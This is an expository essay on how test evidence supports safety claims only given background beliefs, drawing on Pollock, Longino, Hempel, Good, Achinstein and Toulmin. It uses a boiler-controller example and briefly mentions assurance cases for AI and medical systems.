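# How evidence supports a safety claim only given background beliefs, and why arguments should state them

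## Deductive and non-deductive support

A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use, will not cause more than a stated amount of harm. Engineers, regulators and now developers of artificial intelligence support such claims with test results, operating records and expert judgement. Philosophers have studied this kind of support as a question in logic and the theory of knowledge, while engineers have studied it because someone must take responsibility for approving an aircraft or a reactor. Both groups accept that such evidence does not prove the claim, and much of their work concerns how to deal with that limitation.

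Suppose an engineer is testing a controller for a factory's boiler. The controller measures the steam pressure and closes the gas valve when the pressure goes too high. She puts it on a test rig, simulates a dangerous rise in pressure 1,000 times, and sees the valve close every time. She writes, "The controller passed 1,000 tests, so it is safe to install."

Her premise could be true and her conclusion false, even though her argument is reasonable. Suppose the controller contains a relay that sticks in heat, the rig stands in a cool workshop, and the boiler house is hot. Then all 1,000 passes are genuine, and the controller will still fail the first time the factory needs it.

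### Validity and soundness

An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false if all its premises are true. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have absurd premises. The engineer's argument is not valid, as the sticking relay shows, and more testing of the same sort would not make it valid, because the same bad relay could be present even after ten thousand passes in the cool workshop.

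She could easily make the argument valid by adding the premise "Any controller that passes 1,000 tests is safe to install". The conclusion would then follow necessarily, but she may gain little, because any doubt about the step from tests to safety becomes doubt about the new premise, which is false if even one controller passes the tests and later sticks in the heat. Safety engineers disagree about whether it is still worth putting their arguments in this form.

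Her original sentence offers non-deductive support, meaning that the premise makes the conclusion more credible but could be true even if the conclusion were false. For a long time philosophers held that good reasoning had to be deductively valid. The American philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning* (2008), reports that this view came into question in the 1960s and is no longer accepted, because so much reasoning that clearly justifies its conclusions is not deductively valid. For example, someone sees that a wall looks grey and concludes that it is grey, though a white wall can look grey in dim light. Biologists examine some mammals, find them warm-blooded, and conclude that all mammals are. Someone standing between two clock towers reads one, turns to read the other, and reports that they agree, assuming that the first clock did not jump in the meantime.

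The boiler engineer relies on all of these. She trusts what she sees on the rig, and she generalises from 1,000 simulated pressure rises to future real ones. She also assumes that the controller will work in the boiler house in June as it did on the rig in March, which is the clock-tower assumption over a longer interval. Pollock argues that this last assumption cannot come from experience alone. To learn by observation that things tend to keep their properties, one has to recognise the same thing on two occasions, partly by its properties. An engineer can refine the assumption through experience, for example by learning how long relays last, but she has to presume some stability from the start.

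### What new information can do

Deduction is monotonic, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the formal version, in which a conclusion φ that follows from a set of premises Σ also follows from Σ ∪ Σ′, the set that combines Σ with any other set of premises Σ′. This holds because any situation that made everything in Σ ∪ Σ′ true and φ false would also make everything in Σ true and φ false, and no such situation is possible if φ follows from Σ.

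Suppose every controller from batch 7 has a faulty relay, and the boiler's controller comes from batch 7. It follows deductively that the boiler's controller has a faulty relay. This conclusion still follows if we add that the manufacturer has an excellent reputation and that a technician took the relay apart and found nothing wrong with it. The technician's finding contradicts the conclusion, but the way to accommodate it is to give up a premise, most likely the one about the whole batch. Pollock distinguishes deduction by the fact that nobody can rationally retract the conclusion without also retracting one of the premises.

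The engineer's own argument, by contrast, can be weakened by new information. Suppose the workshop was at 20 °C during all 1,000 tests, and the boiler house reaches 55 °C. Her premise is still true, because the controller did pass 1,000 tests, but it no longer gives good reason to conclude that the controller is safe to install. A sensible reader would withdraw that conclusion until somebody knows how the controller behaves in heat. An argument is defeasible when it gives good reason for its conclusion but new information can make it lose its force while its premises stay true.

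The word "defeasible" came into philosophy from the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that exceptional circumstances can defeat a claim to have a contract even when the case fits the standard definition of a contract. He also pointed out that judges have to rule on an incomplete set of facts, those the two parties choose to present. Someone who assesses a safety argument is in a similar position, and often a worse one, since only one party may be choosing the facts.

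A fact can undermine an argument even if it was already in the file. Logicians also recognise a form of retraction in which the reasoner gains no new premise and only works further through the information already at hand. If a reviewer notices the temperature column in the appendix of the test report, the effect on the argument is the same as if a new experiment had revealed those temperatures.

### Three kinds of defeater

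A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. Pollock divided defeaters into rebutting and undercutting ones. In *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*, Prakken and Horty credit him with one of the first formal systems for this kind of reasoning.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. For example, if another factory reports that the same model of controller let the pressure exceed the limit last winter, that is a reason to think this controller is unsafe too. The reason need not be conclusive. In Pollock's example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. A black swan would refute this, but an ornithologist's statement that some swans are not white is also a rebutting defeater, even though ornithologists make mistakes.

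An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. The temperature of the workshop is an example. It gives no particular reason to think that the controller will fail at 55 °C, since plenty of controllers work well at that temperature, but it removes the reason for thinking that success in the workshop shows much about the boiler house. Pollock continues the swan story with a reliable friend who says that the ornithologist is incompetent. The friend's remark is not evidence about swans, and an incompetent ornithologist may be right by accident, but the ornithologist's word is no longer a reason to believe anything about them.

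Engineers usually add undermining defeaters, which attack the evidence itself. Suppose the rig's software logged a pass as soon as the controller sent its closing signal, whether or not the valve moved. Then there would be reason to doubt that the controller passed 1,000 tests. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein apply the threefold division to a medical device whose maker wants to show that the keypad markings are unambiguous and offers logs in which no user made an error. They raise four doubts about the logs. One, that the logs may be inaccurate, is undermining. The other three are undercutting: there may have been too few trials to bring out every confusing situation, the users may have been atypical, or the conditions of use may have been atypical. These three could hold even if the logs were accurate, so checking the logs more carefully would not resolve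 them.

The kind of doubt determines what the engineer should do next. If the rig's software is at fault, she has to repeat the tests or find another record of whether the valve moved. If the temperature is the problem, repeating the tests in the same workshop would waste a week, and she needs a hot chamber. Dismissing an undercutting defeater because nobody has shown that the controller fails in heat is an easy mistake. Nobody has shown that it works in heat either, so the reader's confidence that it does should return to roughly where it stood before the tests. It should not return all the way, because the passes still rule out some gross faults that would show at any temperature.

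Whether a fact undercuts or rebuts can depend on what else one knows. The heat of the boiler house only undercuts for someone who knows nothing about relays, but it also rebuts for someone who knows that this make of relay tends to stick above 50 °C, because that person has a reason to expect failure.

A defeater can itself be defeated. If the manufacturer produces records showing that the controller behaves identically at every temperature up to 85 °C, the worry about the workshop no longer applies, and the original argument supports its conclusion again. The conclusion has then gone from believable to not believable and back, while the 1,000 passes have stayed the same. Sources can also deadlock. Pollock imagines two reliable people coming into a windowless room, one reporting that it is raining and the other that it is not, and he concludes that with no other evidence one should believe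 neither. This seems right as a rule for belief, but it does not settle what the factory should do about its boiler, because somebody must still decide whether to install the controller, even without a view about it.

### Safety cases and fallible knowledge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, connect the practice with a history of accidents in the petrochemical, nuclear and railway industries. Regulators in those industries used to write technical requirements after something had gone wrong, and manufacturers complied with them. This encouraged box-ticking, and the rules lagged behind the technology. Under the newer approach, the manufacturer or operator has to show that it has systematically looked for risks and controlled them, and a safety case is one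 way to show this. Kaas and Habli do not credit safety cases alone for the improvement in safety since then, because attitudes to safety also changed over the same period.

Makers of medical devices and software also write such cases, often calling them "assurance cases", a broader term that covers properties besides safety. According to *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments*, the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that a submission include a separate argument about how much confidence the main argument deserves. This is useful partly because people have to judge the evidence and reasoning at every step, and Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that such judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. The software company BlackBerry QNX tries to make use of this bias by asking the engineer who writes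 the case to argue that the system is unsafe, record rebutting, undermining and undercutting doubts, and then see whether she can eliminate them all.

AI has come into this practice in two ways. First, some AI systems perform tasks in settings where safety already mattered. Kaas and Habli's running example is software that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator, where acting too early or too late does harm. Second, and more recently, developers of large general-purpose models have begun to adopt the format. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. General-purpose models fit the definition awkwardly because a safety case concerns a given use in a given setting. Kaas and Habli observe that developers increasingly build AI systems with no particular use in mind, which other organisations then adapt for their own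 purposes.

According to Kaas and Habli, someone who asserts on the strength of a safety case that a system is safe claims to know it, and that knowledge is fallible. Safety cases are informal arguments, written in ordinary language to persuade somebody about a particular machine in a particular place. Unlike mathematical proofs, informal arguments do not establish their conclusions with certainty. Here Kaas and Habli draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who called the statement that licenses a step from data to claim a "warrant", and who held that most warrants license the step only tentatively, subject to exceptions. For example, the ventilator software may be safe in one hospital with properly trained staff, but it may be unsafe in another hospital or with untrained staff. So a person can know that a system is safe without being able to rule out every way she could be wrong. If the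 system turns out to be unsafe, she was mistaken in thinking that she knew.

The informality of the argument is only part of the reason. If we write the boiler argument in logical symbols and add the premise that makes it valid, every step becomes certain, but we know the premise about controllers no better than before. Kaas and Habli also argue that infallible knowledge would be impossible for AI systems in any case, because their behaviour is uncertain, their inner workings are opaque, and people use them in so many settings. This is true, but nobody has infallible knowledge about a boiler controller either. More plausibly, AI changes how many exceptions there might be and how hard it is to list them beforehand. Software that learned from patients at a London hospital might systematically misjudge patients in Tokyo, and even its designers might not discover this from a full view of its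 internal connections.

Kaas and Habli attach one more condition to knowledge: the belief has to come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding test results. Whether that process is reliable depends on the tests, and people tend to leave this dependence unstated. For example, a developer might tell a colleague that ventilator software is safe to deploy because it scored 0.94 on a standard measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect. That may be enough for the colleague, but a clinician would want to know why the score bears on her patients. Pollock remarks that people naturally omit background premises when they give their reasons, and he recommends restoring them when the aim is to understand the reasoning. Goodenough and colleagues go further and call a successful test result meaningless by itself. The boiler engineer omitted a premise about heat,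 and may never have thought of it. Her 1,000 passes count as evidence that the controller is safe only given further beliefs, including that one.

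## Why a result is evidence only given other beliefs

The engineer's unstated premise about heat illustrates a general point. In *Evidence and Hypothesis* (1979), the philosopher of science Helen Longino argued that people take one fact as evidence for another only in light of some further belief. She set out to describe how this happens in everyday reasoning and in the laboratory.

### Facts without labels

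Longino points out that a fact doesn't by itself show what it is evidence for. Suppose a mother finds red spots on her daughter's stomach and concludes that the girl has measles, because she believes that red spots are a symptom of measles. If she believed that they were a symptom of a stomach disorder, she would conclude that the girl had that instead, and someone who associated red spots with good health would find them reassuring.

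The mother could reach the same conclusion through a different belief. Perhaps she knows nothing about symptoms but trusts a fortune teller, who told her that if spots appeared on a certain day, the child would have a disease called measles. The evidence and the conclusion are the same, but the belief that connects them is now that the fortune teller is reliable. A doctor who heard only "She has spots, so she has measles" would not know which of these beliefs to check.

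Longino calls the connecting beliefs background beliefs or assumptions. These are typically beliefs that one thing causes another or that the two regularly occur together. She compares their role to that of oxygen when someone strikes a match. We say that striking the match caused the flame and leave out the oxygen because it is normally there, although the match would not light without it. The comparison suggests why background beliefs so often go unstated, since people who share a belief have little reason to mention it.

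Background beliefs also determine which aspect of a fact matters. In another of Longino's examples, two men walk into a house, see a grey hat on the bannister, and conclude that Jones is here. One believes that only Jones has a hat of that shade. The other believes that Jones always throws his hat on the bannister that way, so he would have drawn the same conclusion from a brown hat, but not from a grey one on the hat rack. If he instead believed that Smith always throws his hat that way, the two men would draw conflicting conclusions from the same hat, without either making a mistake in reasoning. They might agree that the colour is the better clue, but Longino notes that this judgement also needs a background belief, such as that a shade of grey is harder to reproduce than a hat's position.

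### Two chemists and one gas

Longino uses historical cases, including the discovery of oxygen, to argue that science depends on hidden assumptions, as the reasoning about hats does. In the late eighteenth century, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated mercury in ordinary air until it formed a calx, now called mercury oxide. He then focused sunlight on the calx in a test tube, and it turned back into mercury and gave off a gas. Things burned more brightly and quickly in this gas than in ordinary air, mice were friskier in it, and Priestley felt a slight high when he inhaled it.

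Priestley accepted the theory that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston, which the surrounding air absorbs. On this theory, air that has lost its phlogiston should absorb more of it from a burning object, and faster. So he took the lively burning as evidence that the gas was "dephlogisticated air". The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier had rejected phlogiston. He believed that a metal becomes a calx by combining with a specific proportion of the air, so a gas that came out of a calx should be the part of the air that went in. Since the gas also behaved differently from ordinary air, he took the experiment as evidence of a new gas that combines with others to make up air. He later named it oxygen.

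Both men had the same experimental information, but Priestley relied mainly on how things burned in the gas and Lavoisier on where the gas had come from. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that they saw different things when they looked at the gas. Longino thinks this goes too far, because Lavoisier first worked out his account from Priestley's description of the experiment, so both could use the same description. A manufacturer and a regulator may likewise agree on every line of a test log but disagree about what it shows. They can then look for the background belief they don't share.

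### Hempel's formal account

In the 1940s the philosopher Carl Hempel tried to define confirmation by the logical form of sentences alone. Logicians can tell whether an argument is valid from its form, without knowing anything about its subject. If confirmation worked the same way, anyone could check whether a result supported a hypothesis without relying on background beliefs.

Under Hempel's definition, an observation report directly confirms a hypothesis when it entails the hypothesis's "development", which is the claim the hypothesis would reduce to if only the objects mentioned in the report existed. For example, the hypothesis "All ravens are black" can be written as ∀x(Rx → Bx). If a report mentions a single object, *a*, and only *a* existed, the hypothesis would be equivalent to "if *a* is a raven then *a* is black", or Ra → Ba. The report "*a* is a raven and *a* is black" entails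 this, so a black raven confirms that all ravens are black.

However, a report that *a* is neither black nor a raven also entails "if *a* is a raven then *a* is black", because in standard logic that conditional is true of anything that is not a raven. A white shoe therefore confirms that all ravens are black. In Longino's version, a white elephant is evidence that all grass is green. Hempel accepted this consequence. He argued that it seems absurd only because we already know that the shoe is not a raven, and so bring in information beyond the report.

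Longino objects that evidence and theory rarely share terms. Hempel's definition requires some shared terms, such as "raven" and "black" in both sentences above, but physicists support claims about electrons with descriptions of cloud chambers and spectral lines that do not contain the word "electron". Hempel had made this observation himself to show that no set of rules could lead from observations to new theories. Longino points out that it counts equally against his definition. To get from the cloud chamber to the electron, physicists need beliefs that link what they can see to what they cannot. Longino allows that Hempel's account works for simple generalisations such as Boyle's law on the pressure and volume of a gas, but says that even these rely on the background belief that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.

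Safety claims, like atomic theory and unlike Boyle's law, go beyond what was measured. The engineer's log records signals and valves, but her claim is about harm, so she needs beliefs about steam, steel and where people are standing to connect the two.

Shared terms would not be enough anyway, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed. *Goodman, 'Grue' and Hempel* gives a version of his example about ravens. Call a thing "blite" if it was examined before a certain time and is black, or was not examined before that time and is white. Every black raven examined before that time is an instance of "All ravens are blite", which implies that all the unexamined ravens are white. Similarly, the engineer's 1,000 passes fit "This controller always closes the valve" and "This controller closes the valve until 1 June and sticks afterwards" equally well. She prefers the first because she knows of nothing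 in a relay that would change on 1 June, which is a belief about relays, not about the form of sentences.

Philosophers often take Goodman's work to show that confirmation is not purely formal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evidence*. Longino reports that Hempel later adopted the physicist Pierre Duhem's view that a test bears on a hypothesis only in conjunction with other assumptions. One problem with this view is that a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions is wrong.

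### Support as a change in probability

Philosophers who define support by probability can include the background beliefs in the definition. Let P(H | B) be the probability of a hypothesis H given background beliefs B, and let P(H | E and B) be its probability given B together with some evidence E. Then:

E supports H given B when P(H | E and B) > P(H | B).

Evidence E supports a hypothesis H, given background beliefs B, if E raises the probability of H. If E lowers that probability, it counts against H, and if it leaves the probability unchanged, it is irrelevant. Fitelson (2006), in *The Paradox of Confirmation*, stresses that support in this sense is a relation among E, H and B. The question of whether E supports H is therefore incomplete unless B is specified.

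An equivalent test is often easier to apply. If B leaves open whether H is true, then E supports H given B when E is more probable if H is true than if H is false, assuming B in both cases. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so E supports H when the ratio is above 1 and counts against H when it is below 1.

The British statistician I. J. Good used this approach to show that an instance of a generalisation can count against it. Good (1967), in *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring*, supposes that we know we are in one of two worlds, with these populations of birds:

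| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All birds | 1,000,100 | 1,001,001 |

The hypothesis H is that all the crows in our world are black, which is true in World 1 and false in World 2. Someone picks a bird at random, with every bird equally likely, and it turns out to be a black crow. The probabilities of this are:

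P(black crow | World 1) = 100 / 1,000,100 ≈ 0.0001

P(black crow | World 2) = 1,000 / 1,001,001 ≈ 0.001

A black crow is about ten times as probable in World 2, so seeing one is evidence of about 10 to 1 against H. If we thought the two worlds equally likely beforehand, we should now give H a probability of about 9%.

Good explains this by separating the discovery that the bird is a crow from the discovery that it is black. Crows are about ten times as common in World 2, so picking a crow at all counts about 10 to 1 against H. Its blackness then counts slightly in favour of H, with a likelihood ratio of 1.001, because every crow is black in World 1 and 1,000 out of 1,001 are black in World 2. If the person had gone looking for a crow, knowing that both worlds contained crows, and then reported its colour, the same bird would have been very weak evidence for H. So we need to know how someone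 made an observation before we can tell whether it counts for or against a hypothesis.

The same thing can happen with an operating record. Suppose the boiler's log shows that the pressure rose dangerously last night and that the controller closed the valve. This entry is an instance of "The controller closes the valve whenever the pressure rises dangerously". But suppose also that dangerous rises are rare in well-kept boilers and common in neglected ones, where dirt sometimes makes controllers stick. Then the entry may be a reason to trust the controller less. A pass on the test rig would not have this effect, because there the engineer raises the pressure herself.

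In *The White Shoe*, Hempel (1967) replied that Good's example missed the point. His claim was about what the sentence "This is a crow and it is black" supports by itself, and Good had added a great deal of information about the two worlds. Good responded in 1968 by imagining an infinitely intelligent newborn baby who understands logic, English and probability but has no experience. The baby might think it very unlikely that there are any crows, and so very probable that "All crows are black" is true, since there would be no crows to make it false. Discovering one black crow would make it more credible to the baby that there are crows of other colours, and so less probable that all crows are black.

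Fitelson finds this inconclusive because Good had no theory of what probabilities the baby should start with. He reports that the philosopher Patrick Maher supplied one and showed in 2004 that an instance need not support its generalisation, even with no factual background. Most philosophers in the probabilistic tradition doubt that support without any background makes sense.

Philosophers still argue about the raven paradox. In *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, Karmon (2026) argues that the standard probabilistic solution fails, but he also cites Good's example as the reason for including background knowledge. In any case, Hempel's defence would be little help to someone approving a boiler, because they always have some background knowledge and would be irresponsible to ignore it.

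Support in this sense can also be very slight. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* recounts Peter Achinstein's example of an Olympic swimmer who does training laps on Wednesday. This makes it more probable that he drowned that day than if he had stayed out of the water, but it is hardly a reason to believe he did. Similarly, a manufacturer could truthfully say that a test supports a safety claim when the test is almost worthless, so a reader also needs to know how much it supports the claim, which takes a calculation.

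### Whether evidence is subjective

If background beliefs determine what is evidence, it may seem that anyone can make any fact evidence for anything by holding a suitable belief, and a regulator could not work on that basis. The mother could cite the fortune teller, and a manufacturer who believes that controllers with blue casings never fail could cite the casing's colour as evidence of safety.

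This objection confuses what people take as evidence with what is good evidence. Longino says at the start that she is concerned with what people take as evidence. The mother who trusts the fortune teller does take the spots as evidence of measles, but saying so does not imply that she reasons well.

Achinstein is concerned with good evidence, and he holds that whether one thing is evidence for another does not depend on what anyone thinks about them. For example, a rash may be a good reason to believe that a disease is present even if no medical expert knows of the connection (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). In *Why Philosophical Theories of Evidence Are (and Ought To Be) Ignored*, Achinstein (2000) adds that scientists want evidence to give them a good reason to believe a hypothesis, and that finding out whether something is evidence typically takes empirical investigation.

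Zarri's *Should Scientists Ignore Philosophical Theories of Evidence?* discusses at length the case of cathode rays, which appear when a high voltage is applied across a nearly empty glass tube. The physicist Heinrich Hertz put electrified plates in such a tube and found that they did not deflect the rays. He thought this was conclusive evidence that the rays had no electric charge. Some years later J. J. Thomson got the same result, but he suspected that charged rays would ionise the gas remaining in the tube, and that the ionised gas would neutralise the effect of the plates. When he pumped out enough of the gas, the plates did deflect the rays.

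As Zarri reads him, Achinstein concludes that Hertz's result had never been evidence that the rays were uncharged. Zarri prefers to say it was evidence until Thomson's finding defeated it, because he thinks what counts as evidence depends partly on the shared standards of a community of inquirers. Zarri's account seems better for judging whether Hertz was reasonable, which depends on what Hertz could have known. But someone who works beside a boiler cares more about whether the test results really indicate that it is safe, and Achinstein's account is the right one for that purpose.

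Background beliefs are still necessary on Achinstein's account. Hertz assumed that nothing in the tube was shielding the rays from the plates, and his result was misleading because he was wrong. So evidence is good in Achinstein's sense only if its connection to the hypothesis is real, and someone's belief in that connection is not enough. But people can only act on the connections they know about. A doctor who has never heard that a rash goes with a disease cannot use the rash to diagnose it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy of Science Matters*, some of Achinstein's critics agree that evidence is objective but argue that his ideal is too far removed from the situations in which people have to judge evidence.

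Good's example shows that support can be relative to background beliefs without being a matter of opinion. Whether the church is to the left of the town hall depends on where you stand, not on what you think. Given the two populations of birds and the random choice, a black crow counts about 10 to 1 against H, whoever does the calculation. In real cases, though, an engineer's background beliefs seldom fix all the probabilities she needs. Eagle (2023), in *Probability and Inductive Logic*, argues that degrees of support need not match any actual person's attitudes, but he considers choosing an appropriate starting point the most significant obstacle to views like his.

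Longino answers the charge of subjectivity by dividing objectivity into two parts. People should judge evidence consistently with their background beliefs, and they should state those beliefs so that others can criticise them. Once the manufacturer has written down that controllers with blue casings never fail, a regulator can ask for the failure records by colour. Stating beliefs makes it harder for a bad one to go unexamined, but it does not guarantee the right answer, since everyone involved may share the same mistake. Longino does not claim that rationality leads infallibly to truth.

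### Evidence for the background beliefs

The failure records are evidence about blue casings only given further beliefs, such as the belief that factories report failures honestly. Longino recognises that this threatens a regress. If E is evidence for H in light of B, then whatever we offer as evidence for B is evidence only in light of some further belief B′, and so on. She concludes that evidence can never conclusively settle whether a background belief is correct. To distinguish what is evidence from what people take as evidence, she adds, we would need a way other than evidence to find out whether background beliefs are true.

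This claim is much stronger than a description of what people do, and Achinstein could accept the description while rejecting the stronger claim. Even if nobody can finally establish that a rash goes with a disease, there may still be a fact about whether it does. Thomson's discovery, for example, was about gas that had been in Hertz's tube all along.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of the places where philosophers have proposed the regress might stop. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs rest directly on experience. For example, my belief that my back hurts rests on the pain, and it makes no sense to ask for evidence for a pain. Coherentists such as Donald Davidson reply that only beliefs can justify other beliefs, so justification comes from how beliefs fit together. Reliabilists judge a belief by whether a reliable process produced it, as Kaas and Habli do.

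None of these saves the engineer much work. Experience may justify her belief that the gauge reads six bar, but not that it is accurate. According to reliabilism, her trust in the gauge is justified if the gauge is reliable, but a regulator still has to find out whether it is.

The philosopher Clark Glymour's theory of "bootstrapping" comes closer to what scientists do. They test one part of a theory by relying on other parts, and then test those too. For example, Isaac Newton used Kepler's laws as evidence that every body attracts every other. Kepler's laws describe the planets' orbits but not the forces on them, so Newton connected them to his claim with his own second law of motion, which relates force to mass and acceleration. Critics worry that this is circular. The worry is less serious when scientists can test the borrowed part independently, as they can test the second law with objects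 on Earth.

The engineer can do something similar. Her 1,000 passes support her claim if the workshop was as hot as the boiler house will be. She can check this with a thermometer, if the thermometer is accurate, and check the thermometer against a laboratory's standard, if the laboratory is competent. In practice she will stop checking where nobody has a specific doubt. She could be wrong to stop there, but the choice is not arbitrary. People rely on thermometers for thousands of unrelated purposes, so someone would probably have noticed a general fault in them.

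She has no such assurance about a belief that matters only to her own argument, such as the belief that this boiler house never gets hotter than 20 °C, so she should check that belief first. She can do this without solving the regress. The philosopher John Norton writes, in a passage that Eagle quotes, that inductions get their licence from "facts pertinent to the matter of the induction". Here the pertinent facts are how hot the boiler house gets and what heat does to the relay.

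## Stating the claim and finding the beliefs it depends on

Somebody has to think of heat before the engineer can check how hot the boiler house gets. Her sentence "The controller passed 1,000 tests, so it is safe to install" doesn't mention it. She can look for unstated beliefs, such as one about heat, by writing down exactly what she claims and what she observed, comparing the two, and asking what would have to be true for the observation to support the claim.

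### Writing down the claim and the evidence

She should begin with the claim, because "safe to install" is too vague. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, warn that evidence can't directly support or refute the claims people most want to make, such as "the system is adequately safe", because these claims are either too vague or too far removed from the evidence. A usable claim specifies the system, the use, the harm and the period. She might claim that in its first five years on the factory's main boiler, with a service every year, this controller has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting the boiler burst.

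Changing any of these details can change what evidence she needs. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives an aviation example in which the period matters. American regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the operational life of all aircraft of a type. That could mean 100 million to a billion flights, while test pilots might make only a thousand before certification. Rushby argues that at certification the regulators need confidence only in, say, the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. A thousand flights can be enough for that, given good reason to think the design has no serious faults. If the first six months go well, the flights made in that time become evidence for the next six.

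Next she should write down what she observed and leave out what she concluded from it. "Passed" is a conclusion, so it would be better to write, "From 3 to 7 March, in a workshop at 20 °C, the rig sent one controller 1,000 signals imitating a rise in pressure from six to ten bar. Each time, the gas valve closed within two seconds." This still involves some interpretation, since someone has to recognise a closed valve, but the manufacturer and the regulator can probably both accept it, as Priestley and Lavoisier accepted the same description of their gas. If they can't, they have to settle that disagreement first by a separate argument, as Toulmin points out in *The Uses of Argument*.

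With both statements on paper, she can see where they differ:

| | What she observed | What she claims |
|---|---|---|
| System | One controller, with its software as of March | The controller on the boiler, after any updates |
| Use | Imitation signals at 20 °C | Real steam, in a boiler house at up to 55 °C |
| Harm | The valve closed within two seconds | The boiler will not burst |
| Period | Five days | Five years |

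Every row has a gap that some belief has to fill. In the row for harm, the claim depends on the belief that two seconds is fast enough. This belief is easy to overlook because closing the valve seems to be the controller's whole purpose. The table shows her where she needs beliefs, but she still has to work out what they are.

### Asking what justifies the step

Toulmin built his account of argument around the questions a challenger might ask. Suppose someone says that Harry is a British subject. If a listener asks for evidence, the speaker can answer that Harry was born in Bermuda. The listener may accept this and still ask why that makes Harry a British subject. More facts about Harry would not help, because the listener could ask the same question about them. The speaker needs a warrant, a general statement that justifies the step from the evidence to the claim, such as "A man born in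 Bermuda will be a British subject".

The listener can also challenge the warrant. *Toulmin's Warrants* (Hitchcock, 2002) sets out the rest of the example. The speaker would respond by citing the British Nationality Acts, which are the warrant's "backing". He should also admit possible exceptions, which Toulmin calls conditions of rebuttal, such as that neither of Harry's parents was British or that Harry has changed his nationality. Because of these exceptions, he should say only that Harry is presumably a British subject.

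If someone asks the engineer why she expects a controller that works on the rig to work in the boiler house, she might reply, "Controllers of this make that work on our rig generally work in service," and cite 40 that the factory has installed over the past ten years. She hasn't mentioned heat, but the listener can now ask where those 40 controllers were and how hot it was there. He could not ask that if she had said only, "If this controller works on the rig, it will work on the boiler," because that statement covers no other cases for him to examine.

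Hitchcock argues that an argument usually has no single correct warrant. For example, people say that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The warrant might be that anything no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal, or that anything no more dangerous than something else that is legal should be. Hitchcock thinks we should ask whether any of these warrants is well established, and that it is a mistake to ask which one the argument really assumes. So the engineer should choose whichever warrant she can best support, whether it covers this make of controller, all controllers with relays, or everything the factory tests on its rig. A broader warrant gives her more cases to learn from but probably has more exceptions.

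Some critics of Toulmin claimed that people often can't tell warrants from data in practice. Hitchcock tried to tell them apart in 50 arguments sampled at random from the books in a university library, and had no difficulty with 49. Although he was judging a method he favours, his result suggests that the question "How do you get there?" usually has an answer. But people tend to answer with reasons they already had in mind, so an engineer who has never thought about heat is unlikely to mention it.

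### Supposing that the claim is false

To get beyond what she already had in mind, she can suppose that all her observations are accurate and that the boiler burst anyway, and then try to explain how. Her explanations have to fit the observations as well as the accident. "The valve was stuck from the start" does not fit, because she watched it close. But several other stories do:

- The relay stuck in the heat.
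- Dirt clogged the boiler's pressure sensor, so the controller never received a signal.
- A technician bypassed the controller during a repair and forgot to reconnect it.
- The valve closed in time, but the boiler had corroded and burst at normal pressure.

The opposite of each story is a belief her argument depends on: that the relay works in heat, that the sensor reports the true pressure, that technicians reconnect the controller, and that the boiler is sound. Only the first is about the controller itself. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, write such doubts as clauses beginning with "unless". One example is the claim that a small drone's battery has enough charge to complete the flight, which they challenge with "Unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated".

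This exercise is useful even when the claim is true. Rushby recounts an example from the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that shows two o'clock and believes that is the time. She is right, but only by luck, because the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. If she had asked how the clock could show two when it was not two, she might have thought of a stopped clock, and she could have checked by watching it for a minute. Similarly, a factory may run a controller for years without an accident because the boiler house has never been hot enough to make the relay stick.

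Which doubts are found depends heavily on who looks for them. A technician who has spent years repairing boilers would probably think of the bypassed controller sooner than the engineer who designed the tests. According to Gohar and colleagues, the search usually has no set structure and relies on the judgement and creativity of analysts, who are prone to confirmation bias. Rushby thinks the best remedy is to have several reviewers with different points of view ask "what if this happens?" at each step. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest arguing the opposite case, as engineers at BlackBerry QNX do.

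### Changing one condition at a time

A more mechanical approach is to list the conditions of the tests and of the intended use, such as temperature, humidity, electricity supply, the age of the parts and the training of the operators. The engineer then imagines changing one condition and nothing else, and asks whether her 1,000 results would still be a good reason to believe the claim. They would if someone repainted the boiler house, but they might not if the temperature rose from 20 °C to 55 °C. Her argument therefore depends on the belief that the boiler house stays cool or that heat does not affect the relay.

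A checklist helps her avoid listing only the conditions she already worries about. Gohar and colleagues collected published doubts about safety arguments and sorted them into seven categories. Their examples of changed conditions include physical faults, pilot mistakes, wrongly configured monitors, radio interference and strong winds. They also list ways evidence can fail to fit the conditions of use. For example, tests of the maximum wind speed for a drone may not have included turbulence, or a wind prediction model may have been trained on data that left out the effect of tall buildings. They had only six safety arguments from ten papers, and they acknowledge that relying on known kinds of doubt may lead people to overlook new ones.

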